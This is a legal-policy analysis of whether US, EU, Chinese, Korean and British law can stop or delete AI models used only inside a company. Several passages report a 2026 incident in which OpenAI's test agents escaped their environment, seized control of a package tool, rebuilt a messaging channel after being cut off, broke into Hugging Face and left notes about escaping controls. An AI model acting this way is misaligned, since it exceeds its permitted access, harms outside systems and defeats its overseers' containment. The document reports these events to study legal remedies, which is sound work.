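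An order restricting use would be easier to justify. The FTC can include "fencing-in" terms, which go somewhat beyond the original violation to prevent another one. It can also act when a company has made no false statement if a practice is unfair, meaning that it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. People whose data was on a hacked company's servers could not have avoided an attack by someone else's test agents. The FTC has long used this test against companies with weak data security, and weak containment of an internal model is a similar failing.

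A court could reject such an order for being too vague. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because it required reasonable data security without telling the company what to do or stop doing. An order to keep internal models "under control" would have the same defect, but an order to keep a named model off any network connected to the internet would not.

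On 14 October 2026 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which are similar to subpoenas, for documents on safety incidents, according to an Axios report cited in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

### EU data-protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to the processing of personal data, which includes collecting it, storing it and training a model on it. Under Article 58(2), national data-protection authorities can impose "a temporary or definitive limitation including a ban on processing" (point (f)) and order a company to erase personal data (point (g)). If a model's weights contain personal data, storing or running the model is also processing, so a ban would stop internal use whether or not the model was on the market.

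In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national data protection authorities, issued Opinion 28/2024 at the request of Ireland's authority. When a company has trained a model on personal data unlawfully, the possible measures include erasing the training dataset "and/or the AI model itself", according to Fox Rothschild's *What happens if an AI model is developed with unlawfully processed personal* (2024). An authority must consider whether the measure is proportionate, including whether the company could retrain the model instead. CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024* adds that authorities might order retraining, and William Fry, an Irish law firm, describes destroying an entire model as a measure for severe cases.

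*Processing Personal Data in the Context of AI Models*, a scholarly note on the Opinion, explains that an authority can order deletion on its own initiative, but that this may be technically complex for AI models. A company can remove a person's row from a database, but what a model learned from that row is spread across the model's weights. A developer can argue that it cannot erase one person's data, and the authority can answer that the developer must then erase or retrain the whole model.

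A developer's best defence is that its model is anonymous. Under the Opinion, a model is anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood of extracting personal data from it, whether by analysing its weights or by querying it. According to A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*, unlawful training should not make later use of an anonymous model unlawful if that use involves no personal data.

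Keeping a model internal could help the developer here. The Opinion accepts that an authority may assess a model open to the public differently from one that only employees can reach, since fewer people can try to extract data from an internal model. That is sensible for privacy, but it could let a developer make the GDPR harder to apply to a model by not releasing it. An authority could reply that the employees of an AI company have the weights and know better than almost anyone how to extract data from them.

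The GDPR covers processing connected with a company's European office, and it covers foreign companies when their processing relates to offering goods or services to people in the EU or to monitoring their behaviour there. If OpenAI trained an internal model in the United States on conversations from European ChatGPT users, an authority would have a strong claim to jurisdiction. If the company used only public web pages and never offered the model to Europeans, it could argue that the training related to none of these activities.

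Regulators have already interrupted AI use and training:

- In March 2023 Italy's authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about a month, until it had made changes that the authority accepted.
- In June 2024 Meta postponed training on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts after a request from Ireland's authority. It began about a year later, with a way for users to object.
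- In August 2024 the Irish authority took X to court over its use of Europeans' posts to train the chatbot Grok. X agreed to suspend this use and later made the commitment permanent.

The Irish cases are more relevant to internal models because they concerned training, whereas OpenAI could satisfy the Italian authority by blocking a product. But both companies in the Irish cases were using posts from social networks with millions of users who could notice and complain. A developer that reuses data it already holds to train an unreleased model may attract no attention. X is also not known to have deleted any version of Grok as part of its commitment.

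An order to delete data can be weak against a company that does not cooperate. Authorities in several countries told Clearview AI, an American face-recognition company with no EU office, to delete photos of their residents. In 2023 the French authority imposed a further €5.2 million penalty because Clearview had not shown that it had complied. The large AI developers would find a fine much harder to ignore because they have European offices and customers.

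### Copyright

A company can infringe copyright by making a copy that no outsider sees. Under section 503 of the US Copyright Act, a court can impound infringing copies during a case and, in its final judgment, order their "destruction or other reasonable disposition". The same section covers articles that can be used to reproduce infringing copies, such as moulds and printing plates.

A copyright owner could argue that a model falls under both parts of section 503. If the model has memorised a novel and can recite long passages, its weights arguably contain a copy, and may also be an article for reproducing one, like a printing plate. When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, it asked for the destruction of all GPT models and training sets that incorporated its work.

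The developer's first defence is fair use, which allows some copying without permission. In June 2025 a federal judge in California held that training Anthropic's models on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then settled with the authors for $1.5 billion and agreed to destroy the pirated files, but it did not have to destroy any models. Levy's *OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI Hit With Copyright Suit from Writers* reports that the settlement pays about $3,000 per work. The writers in that later suit reject the sum as far too low, since a jury can award up to $150,000 for each work that a company wilfully infringed. Other courts may treat training differently. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that the judge in music publishers' case against Anthropic over song lyrics called the company's fair-use arguments "slippery".

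A copyright owner who wins in court is not entitled to have the model destroyed, because section 503 leaves that decision to the judge. The judge could instead award money, order the developer to filter the model's output, or require it to leave the work out of future training. Destroying a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars because it memorised some song lyrics would be extreme by comparison.

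No US court is publicly known to have ordered a developer to destroy a frontier model over copyright, but courts in Germany and England have ruled on whether a model contains copies of its training data. In November 2025 a court in Munich held that OpenAI's models contained reproductions of German song lyrics they had memorised, and granted an injunction against OpenAI. In the same month the High Court in London held that Stability AI's image model was not an "infringing copy" because it did not store the pictures it was trained on. The two courts applied different laws and considered different evidence of memorisation, so a US judge could find support for either view of whether weights contain copies.

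A settlement between Warner Music and Suno, a company whose AI generates songs, came closer to removing a model. In November 2025 Suno agreed to launch new models trained on licensed music and to retire its existing ones when it did. Retiring a model means withdrawing it from customers, so Suno could still keep the old models for research unless the contract says more than the companies announced.

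Copyright owners also have trouble finding out what an internal model contains. They usually test whether a public chatbot recites their work, but they cannot test a model they have never heard of. Once they have sued over a released model, they can ask the court to order the developer to disclose related models, which may reveal an internal model trained on the same data.

### What followed the breach of July 2026

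Most of the claims since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July concern the models' actions and OpenAI's response, not how the company had trained the models. The table draws on *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026), *Alabama subpoenas OpenAI over alleged data breach* (Alabama Public Radio, 2026), *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) and Bot Mutiny's November report.

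| Date in 2026 | Who acted | Form and legal basis | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 August | 15 state attorneys general | Letter | Preserve all records; stop the tests until OpenAI shows it can control them |
| 24 August | Alabama's attorney general | Subpoena under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act | Documents and data |
| 28 September | Florida's attorney general | Motion in an existing consumer-protection suit | A ban on developing new models without independent safeguards |
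| 29 September | Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit | Lawsuit under California's unfair-competition and computer-crime laws | An order against unauthorised access to computers |
| 12 November | Four nonprofits | Lawsuit against five AI companies for unfair competition and public nuisance | A freeze on frontier development |

House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) also wrote to OpenAI with questions at the end of July. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* that Senator Josh Hawley gave the company until 1 October to answer 16 questions.

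In their letter, the attorneys general told OpenAI to stop the tests but also to keep every record, including any notes the agent had left "for future versions of itself" about escaping controls. The model is also evidence, since an expert might want to run it again to see how it behaves. A company that deleted the model's weights after receiving such a letter could face penalties for destroying evidence. While investigations and lawsuits continue, keeping the model in secure storage is therefore safer for the company than deleting it.

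Alabama Daily News reports that Alabama is investigating whether OpenAI's "inability or unwillingness to ensure the safety of its products" broke consumer law. The word "products" is a problem for the state because the internal model that carried out most of the attack was never a product. Alabama could rely on what OpenAI told consumers about ChatGPT's safety, or on the role played in the attack by GPT-5.6 Sol, a model on sale.

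Florida faces the same difficulty with a much larger request. Its original suit, filed in June, alleged that OpenAI had marketed ChatGPT as safe although it gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan killings, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The state also claims negligence and product liability, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). Dickerson's *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (2026) reported in September that a federal judge had returned the case to state court. Two weeks later Florida asked that court for a temporary injunction.

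If the judge granted the motion as written, OpenAI would need independent safeguards before it built a new model, even one it never meant to sell. But Florida's consumer law applies to "trade or commerce", which it defines as advertising, providing, offering or distributing goods or services. The state would have to show that building an internal model is part of one of these activities, or that a limit on development is necessary to correct false claims about a product. OpenAI could also object to a Florida state court supervising research in California.

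Florida's best argument may be OpenAI's own statements. The state argues in its motion that the companies have "asked the government to tie them to the mast" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI told Reuters after the filing that it had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until it had more safeguards. The pause gives the state some of what it wanted, but it also lets OpenAI argue that there is no longer an emergency for the judge to address. The court had not ruled by mid-November.

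### Computer-crime law and the problem of intent

The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. This is a crime whether the intruder uses a commercial program or a private one. If a person at OpenAI had told the agents to break into Hugging Face, the Act would clearly apply.

Nobody gave such an instruction, and the Act is hard to apply without one. Prosecutors would have to prove that the access was intentional, not merely careless, even for offences that require only recklessness about the damage. The law normally treats the intent of employees acting for a company as the company's own, and OpenAI's employees intended the agents to attack targets inside a closed test.

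Bot Mutiny reports that, according to METR's investigation, some of the agents recognised that their conduct was "out of scope and unethical". If an employee had written that before breaking into a server, a court could attribute the employee's intent to the company. An AI agent is not a legal person or an employee, and courts have not settled whether a company can have intent through one. If courts decided that a company could, a developer might commit a crime whenever its agents knowingly escaped, however careful the developer had been.

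LASST instead tries to prove knowledge through OpenAI's staff. Its complaint, as summarised by Bot Mutiny, relies on warnings before the attack. Agents had reached the internet by 26 May through Artifactory, a tool that supplied software packages to the test environment, and on 26 June they took administrator control of it. OpenAI took the tool offline on 5 July and resumed the evaluations two days later. The agents then quickly built a new channel for messages. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports LASST's argument that the company "straightforwardly violated California law" by failing to restrain agents it knew were out of control.

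California's computer-crime law covers anyone who "knowingly" and without permission causes a computer to be accessed, so LASST does not have to prove that OpenAI wanted the break-in. It must still prove knowledge, and staff who knew in June that agents could get out did not necessarily know in July that agents would enter Hugging Face's servers. The decision to resume the tests is strong evidence of recklessness, but a judge would have to decide whether it also shows knowledge.

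A California provision in force since 1 January 2026 helps LASST with part of this. Section 1714.46 of the Civil Code stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from defending a claim on the ground that the AI caused the harm autonomously. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) quotes LASST's position that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents." But LASST must still prove its claim, including that somebody had the necessary knowledge if the computer-crime law requires it. The provision also refers to harm "to the plaintiff", and the agents attacked Hugging Face, not LASST.

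Both the federal Act and California's let a victim who has suffered enough loss ask a court for an injunction. Hugging Face has not sued. Tyler Whitmer, LASST's founder, told *Wired* there were "structural reasons" for this, but the remarks Bot Mutiny quotes don't explain them. The two companies are now working together on security, and OpenAI has given Hugging Face special access to its models for defensive work. LASST instead sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private parties enforce other laws if they have lost money or property themselves. It claims as its loss the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing people about the breach. California's Supreme Court accepted in 2023 that diverted staff time can be enough, which gives its argument some support.

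LASST wants an order forbidding OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation, directly or through agents. It has not asked for the model's destruction. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". If LASST won, OpenAI could still use the same model in a sealed environment, but it would risk contempt of court if the agents got out again after clear warnings. That risk might make OpenAI more cautious about resuming a test.

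### Forfeiture and seizure

After a conviction under the federal Act, the court must order the offender to forfeit personal property used to commit the crime. Servers clearly qualify. The government already confiscates intangible property such as cryptocurrency and internet domain names, which suggests that it could confiscate a model's weights too, though a developer might argue that it cannot confiscate a file that exists in many copies. California's law is clearer, because it makes "software or data" that the offender owned and used in the crime subject to forfeiture.

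Unlike deletion, forfeiture takes the property from its owner, so the government could end up holding a model that can break into other companies' systems. Forfeiture also follows a conviction, so it might come years after the attack.

Investigators can act sooner with a search warrant. Under federal criminal procedure, a judge can authorise them to seize evidence of a crime or property used to commit one if there is probable cause, a much lower standard than the proof needed for conviction. Investigators need not tell the developer beforehand. They often copy data and leave the original, but they could ask a judge to let them remove every copy they found. This may be the fastest legal way to take an internal model away from a company. Because a warrant requires probable cause that somebody committed a crime, it would work better against a developer that ordered an attack than against one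 whose model attacked unprompted.

### Negligence and public nuisance

A negligence claim avoids the problem of intent, because the victim has to show only that the developer failed to take reasonable care and caused harm. Courts normally award compensation. To get an injunction, the victim would have to show that more harm was likely and that money could not make up for it. Since OpenAI has quarantined the internal model, it could argue that a court has nothing left to forbid. But a judge does not have to accept a voluntary promise as enough, especially if the company could lift the quarantine the next day.

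Public nuisance law is better suited to stopping an activity. In California it covers conduct that harms health or interferes with property for a considerable number of people, and a court can order whoever is responsible to end it. The four nonprofits that sued in November rely on it alongside the Unfair Competition Law. They allege that five practices are unlawful, according to Bot Mutiny. Two of these, recursive self-improvement (using AI to build more capable AI) and the development of artificial general intelligence, can take place entirely inside a company.

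Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites both past incidents and the companies' own predictions. The incidents include an attempt to hack a digital library at the University of New Mexico and a false report to the Philadelphia police. The complaint also cites a warning in Anthropic's stock-market filing that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. The plaintiffs treat such statements as admissions. The companies will probably reply that the statements are honest warnings about what might happen and do not prove that any particular model is about to cause harm.

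Judging by earlier cases, a nuisance claim could work better against an internal model than against a product. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, partly because the company no longer controlled the pills after selling them. Keeping a model internal takes it outside most product rules, but it also means the developer controls the model at all times and can end the danger by switching it off, which would help a plaintiff in a nuisance case.

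The nonprofits have asked for much more than that. Their proposed freeze on frontier development at five companies would stop much work that has harmed nobody, and judges are supposed to fit an injunction to the harm. A request to suspend one named model after it had attacked a hospital would have a better chance. A separate lawsuit puts the opposite pressure on the companies by accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow down.

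### A dangerous model and a harmless one

Suppose a company has two models that it uses only internally. It trained the first entirely on licensed text and non-personal data. During a test that staff believed was secure, this model broke into a hospital's network. The company trained the second on children's pictures that it had collected through an app without parental consent. That model has only ever sorted family photographs by colour.

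The FTC would probably ask the company to delete the second model, a remedy it has used often. The data cases offer no basis for deleting the first model, because no unlawful data went into it. A European authority could order the company to erase any patient records the model had copied, but could order it to erase the model itself only if the company had also trained it on those records. The hospital could sue for negligence and ask a judge to suspend the model. Forfeiture would require proof of a crime, and perhaps nobody intended to commit one.

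These results fit the laws' purposes. A deletion order takes from a company something it should not have gained, and the harm to the children's privacy was done whether or not the model is dangerous. The FTC's record therefore does not show that the United States has a general power to delete unsafe AI.

An authority worried about the first model might still look for a data violation. It might find one in most frontier models, because developers have trained them on vast collections of web pages, books and user conversations, and some of that material may be unlawful. But a court could see that the authority's real concern lay elsewhere and reject deletion as disproportionate. Even if the order stood, the developer could retrain the model without the offending data. The new version would probably be just as good at breaking into hospitals, and the data violation would no longer be grounds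 for deleting it.

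## How China, South Korea and the United Kingdom treat internal use

China's main rules on generative AI expressly exclude companies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. EU lawyers still argue about whether EU law covers internal use. South Korea's AI law has no such exclusion, but it defines the developers it covers as those that provide AI to somebody. The United Kingdom has no law on frontier AI, so an official who wanted to stop an internal model there would have to find a general power that applies.

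### China's exemption for AI that the public cannot use

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and six other government bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services in July 2023. Article 2 applies them to services that provide generated text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. It exempts companies, research institutes and other organisations that develop or use generative AI but do not offer such services to the public there.

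The regulator added this exemption after its draft of April 2023, which mentioned research and development alongside public services and exempted nobody. The regulator therefore seems to have deliberately chosen not to cover unreleased models.

A Chinese developer therefore has less to prove than one relying on the EU's research exemptions, because it does not have to show that its research is scientific or that its products could do without the internal model. It can use an unreleased model to write code or train a successor for as long as it likes. Once the successor is offered to the public, the provider must use training data and foundation models from lawful sources. Officials can ask where the data came from, and might then learn of the internal model that produced it.

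Even where the Measures apply, their strongest sanction is an order to suspend the service. A company could obey that order and continue using the model internally.

Most later Chinese AI rules also concern services. China Money Network's *China’s New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026) describes rules, in force since 15 July 2026, for services that imitate human traits to keep up an emotional relationship with users. The rules led ByteDance and Alibaba to switch off features of their public apps. Among the services the rules exclude, workplace assistants are the closest to an internal coding agent.

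China's rules on ethics review come closer to covering internal models because they apply to research. In April 2026, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other agencies issued trial measures for AI ethics review. According to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, institutions are primarily responsible for reviewing themselves. A review can happen long before release, but the people who decide whether a project may continue normally work for the developer or answer to it.

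A general AI law could change this. The National People's Congress put AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but no official draft has appeared, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*.

### Chinese network and data laws

Article 1 of the 2023 Measures, as translated in Digital Policy Alert's *China*, lists the broader laws they are based on, including the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. These three laws can apply even when a company offers no service to the public.

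An amendment to China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, added an article on AI. The Library of Congress' *China* (2026) reports that the new Article 20 affirms state support for AI development and calls for stronger risk prevention and supervision. But Legal 500 finds no detailed compliance duties in it, so a regulator could hardly base an order on Article 20 alone.

An older, more useful part of the law lets provincial or national authorities summon the head of a company if they find a serious security risk in its network or if an incident occurs. The company must then take the measures they require to remove the danger. The law applies to anyone who owns or runs a computer network in mainland China, and CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that has translated the amended text, describes its duties as covering network service providers, app developers and other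 users of networks. An internal model that had broken out of its test environment would plausibly be such a danger, and disconnecting or stopping it would be an obvious measure. The law does not mention models or their deletion, but a Chinese developer is much less likely than an American one to challenge the extent of this power in court.

The Data Security Law has a similar power for risky data processing, and its penalties include suspending the business concerned.

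The Personal Information Protection Law requires a company to delete personal information that it has processed unlawfully. If deletion is technically difficult, the company must stop all processing except storage and necessary security measures. If a regulator decided that a model's weights contained unlawfully obtained personal data, and the developer showed that it could not remove the data, the developer could store the weights but not run them. OpenAI voluntarily did much the same with IM1. As in Europe, the developer could reply that the weights contain no personal information.

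### The draft export controls of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 the Chinese commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. The Ministry of Commerce's notice (商务部, 2026) invited comments until 15 November and required exporters to register any transfer of the listed technologies from the day of the notice until the revised catalogue takes effect.

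The draft defines models by what they are, and does not ask whether anyone sells them. 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article from the Chinese magazine *Southern Window*, sets out the proposed thresholds. The core technology of a large model is restricted if the model meets any one of three conditions:

- its training took at least 10^26 operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters (weights);
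- it ranks among the ten most capable in the world.

Agents have separate thresholds, including the ability to run 60 or more of them together. The draft would ban exports of some technology outright, such as models trained on data that the state classes as "core".

The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. According to the article, ERNIE 5.0, a model from the search company Baidu with more than 2 trillion parameters, does not qualify because it is closed. A model that the developer has never shown to anyone does not qualify either, so on paper the draft is stricter towards secret models than towards open ones.

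China's rule restricts only transfers abroad. The registration duty covers selling the technology to a foreign buyer, licensing it for use abroad, and a foreign party's takeover of whoever owns or controls it. The commerce ministry can add other cases by notice. Its spokesperson told the state news agency Xinhua that the test is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside (谢 and 黄, 2026, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*).

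Suppose a developer in Shenzhen has a laboratory in Singapore and an unreleased model of 3 trillion parameters. Its staff in Shenzhen can use the model freely, because nothing crosses the border. Engineers in Singapore can probably send prompts to it too, since the ministry excludes access through programming interfaces and apps from the controls. The company would need a licence to copy the weights to servers in Singapore, though the ministry promises automatic licences for lower-risk cases such as a company's own cloud abroad. The listed cases do not include showing the technology to a foreign engineer in Shenzhen, which American export law could treat as an export.

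China's Ministry of Commerce says one of its aims is to keep AI "under human control" (Chan, 2026, *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*). Its draft export rules do little towards that aim for internal models because, like American export law, they depend on who receives a model and not on how the model behaves.

The first registrations were also for models that companies wanted to share externally. DeepSeek and MiniMax, two Chinese developers, had registered by 22 October to release models openly and license them for use overseas, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026). A developer that uses its model only internally has nothing to register.

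China can also block the sale of an AI company. In April 2026 its investment-review office prohibited Meta's purchase of Manus, an agent developer that had moved its headquarters from China to Singapore. Manus announced in August that the deal was over. The decision kept Manus's technology from a foreign owner but did not restrict Manus's own use of it.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since 22 January 2026. Most of its duties fall on "AI business operators", defined as those that develop and provide AI or that use AI provided by a developer to offer their own products or services. A company that only uses AI for its own work is not an operator. Read literally, the Act does not cover a laboratory that builds a frontier model and provides nothing to anyone.

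Few frontier developers are in that position, because nearly all of them also sell AI. The definition describes the company, and Article 32 does not clearly limit its safety duties to the models that the company provides. It requires AI business operators to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the life of any AI system trained with more than a set amount of computation, to have a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and to send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. A company with a public chatbot and a stronger internal model is already an AI business operator, so the ministry could argue that the duties apply to both models.

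The company would answer that it is an operator only for the AI it provides. The decree implementing the Act releases operators from the duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI if they use the AI only for internal work. This supports the ministry, because the exemption would be unnecessary if the Act never covered internal use, and the decree has no matching exemption from the safety duties. It also supports the company, because it suggests that the government did not want to burden internal use. The wording of Article 32 favours the ministry slightly, but the Act is less than a year old and the point appears to be untested.

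The decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations and adds further conditions, including that the system uses the most advanced technology and could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. When the Act took effect, the government believed that no existing model met all the requirements. That view would be hard to defend for the strongest models of late 2026. The Act covers conduct abroad only if it affects the Korean market or users in Korea, so it would usually not apply to an American developer's internal model.

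If the ministry suspects a breach, it can demand documents and send officials to inspect the company's premises. If it finds one, it can order the company to take the measures needed to stop or correct the violation. The order is tied to the violation, not to any danger from the model. A developer that had never assessed its internal model could expect an order to assess it, and perhaps to stop using it until then, but deleting the model would not correct the missing assessment. Completing the assessment would end the violation, even if it showed that the model was dangerous.

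South Korea's penalties for noncompliance are also small. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

South Korea's privacy regulator has gone further than its AI ministry. In January 2025 the Personal Information Protection Commission found that the payment company Kakao Pay had sent data on about 40 million people to Alipay, in China, without their consent. Alipay had used the data to build a model that scored how likely Apple's customers were to lack the money for a purchase. The Commission ordered Alipay to destroy the model. The model was small, consumers never saw or used it directly, and the order did not require proof that it was on the market. But, as in the American deletion cases, the Commission could order deletion because the data had been shared unlawfully.

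### The United Kingdom's general powers

In July 2024 the British government promised legislation covering developers of the most powerful AI models, but it had not published a bill by the end of 2025. Lord Holmes proposed a new AI authority in a private member's bill in the House of Lords, but such bills seldom pass without the government's support.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body set up in 2023, probably has more experience of testing frontier models than any other state evaluator. Developers including OpenAI and Anthropic have let it test models before release, and in December 2025 Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, agreed to share proprietary models, data and ideas with it for research. But the institute has no statutory powers, so it can see an internal model only if the developer offers it, and it cannot stop anyone from using one.

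Britain and South Korea also obtained a promise that applies whether or not a model is released, though no authority can enforce it. At their Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Naver and China's Zhipu AI, committed not to "develop or deploy" a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that they would set themselves.

The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data-protection regulator, has the most practical power. It can order an organisation to stop processing personal data or to erase it, with as little as 24 hours' notice in urgent cases. In February 2024 it told Serco Leisure to stop using face recognition and fingerprints to check the attendance of more than 2,000 of its own employees, and to destroy the biometric data that it had no legal duty to keep. Serco had not sold the system to anybody. A similar order could stop an AI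 developer from running an internal model on personal data, or from running one whose weights contained such data.

British cyber security rules require operators of services that the public depends on, such as energy, transport and cloud computing, to secure their networks. The rules do not normally cover a developer's internal research. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would add large data centres, including the biggest of those that serve only their owner. It would also let ministers give regulated companies directions on national security grounds. Such a direction to a data centre's owner might be the nearest thing in British law to an order to disconnect a model, although Parliament had in mind attacks on the data centre, not attacks from inside it.

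Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, UK ministers can block or impose conditions on the acquisition of a company or an asset, even if there is no public product. In July 2022 they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company, so they could presumably stop a developer from licensing an unreleased model. They could also attach conditions to an investment in the developer, including limits on who may access the model's weights. But they can act only when there is an acquisition to review, so they cannot use the Act against a British company that builds a model with its own money and keeps it.

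The broadest power comes from a law rarely associated with AI, the UK's Civil Contingencies Act 2004. It lets the government make emergency regulations, including for the confiscation or destruction of property, when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or the country's security. If an internal model were disrupting hospitals or the electricity supply, ministers could in principle have its weights seized or destroyed, whoever owned them and whatever data they were trained on. Ministers would have to show that existing law was not enough and that the measure was proportionate, and the regulations lapse after 30 days. The government did not use this power even during the COVID-19 pandemic, so a model would have to be doing great harm already before ministers used it.

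### How far the three countries share the market boundary

| | Does the law apply before release? | Can an authority order a stop? | Can it order deletion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | The generative AI rules do not; network and data laws do | Probably, under network and data laws | Of personal data; no express power over models |
| South Korea | The AI Basic Act perhaps, if the company already provides AI; privacy law does | Yes, to end a breach of either law | Yes, if unlawful data went into the model |
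| United Kingdom | There is no frontier AI law; data-protection law does | Yes, for personal data; otherwise mainly in an emergency | Of personal data; of any property in an emergency |

China and South Korea tie their AI rules to providing AI to others, as the EU mostly does. China's exemption applies to each service separately, so a company with a popular chatbot can still keep its next model outside the rules by using it only internally. South Korea's definition applies to the company as a whole, and may cover everything a company builds once it sells any of it. Britain has not written such a law, so it has not settled whether internal use would be covered.

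Privacy and network-security laws in all three countries cover internal use, because they regulate what an organisation does with data and computers. Privacy law does not apply to a model trained without personal data, but Chinese officials could still act against the network it ran on. In Britain and South Korea, a company that sold no AI and took no foreign investment could probably run such a model until it caused an emergency or somebody used it to commit a crime.

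## Proposals to extend legal powers to internal use

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would let the secretary of commerce suspend a model that only its developer's staff use, even if the case involved no customer, foreign employee or unlawfully collected photograph. Congress has not passed this bill or two others that are relevant to internal models, and all three lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

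### What could replace release as the trigger

A law that applies before a model's release needs a different trigger. Training computation is the easiest to check early, because a developer knows roughly how large a run will be before it begins. SB 1047 relied on it, and all three bills use it to decide which models they cover. But, as with the state laws, a model below the threshold can be as capable as one above it.

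A law could instead apply to anyone who holds a model with a dangerous ability, such as breaking into well-defended networks without help. It would then cover dangerous models of any size and leave out large, harmless ones. But somebody would have to test a model before anyone knew whether the law applied to it. The classified hacking tests under Executive Order 14409 work this way, though only for developers that volunteer.

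Lawmakers could also regulate particular internal tasks. Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose which models do "privileged tasks", and a law might apply once staff let a model start training runs or edit the software that monitors it. Such a law would follow the risk closely, since those permissions make a model more dangerous. However, outsiders cannot see permissions change, so enforcement would depend on company logs and on employees willing to talk. Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research recommend that companies set rules for who may use an internal model and for what, and share selected information with the government. Neither proposal would let an official stop a model.

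An incident is the easiest trigger to prove, but it occurs later than the others. A law can combine triggers. For example, it can use computation to decide who must report and evidence of danger to decide when an official may intervene.

### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its ban on deployment covers only external release, because "deploy" means giving access to a system "outside the custody of the developer". Its other duties apply to a developer from "taking steps to initiate a training run". The developer must then take part in the programme and, on request, give the department its code, training data and weights. Refusing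 would cost at least $1 million a day, whether or not the company had released anything. Kwon and Casper treat the bill as taking effect only on external release, but that is true only of the deployment ban.

The ban could also affect internal models indirectly, because it applies to any person who has not met the disclosure duties and is not limited to the system that the person withheld. A company that withheld the weights of a secret model from the department could therefore not lawfully release its next product.

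The department could learn a great deal about an internal model in this way, but it could not order a developer to stop using the model. It could recommend containment measures and propose future rules to Congress. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a blog post on the bill, calls the bill "a de facto regulatory scheme" because a penalty backs the duty to provide information. That is a fair description of the disclosure rules, but officials would still need another law to act on alarming test results.

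### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. The bill would let the secretary of homeland security order a company to stop running a model, cut off its users or shut it down. The secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence.

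It is unclear whether the bill covers internal models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the bill as covering only systems that a company offers to third parties, which is the natural reading for a developer that sells nothing. The wording is less clear for a developer with products. The bill defines a "covered technology" as any AI system whose training computation would cost more than $100 million at cloud prices, and doesn't mention release. The condition about third parties appears in the definition of a "covered entity", which must also earn at least $500 million a year from the technology. OpenAI would presumably meet that definition because of ChatGPT. The bill would then require OpenAI to be able to stop "a covered technology of such covered entity", and that wording fits an internal model that was expensive enough to train.

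The developer would answer that "such technology" refers throughout to the system on sale. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) slightly supports this reading, because it describes the problem as companies "deploying" ever more advanced models. The secretary could extend the definitions by rule, but adding a sentence to the bill would be safer.

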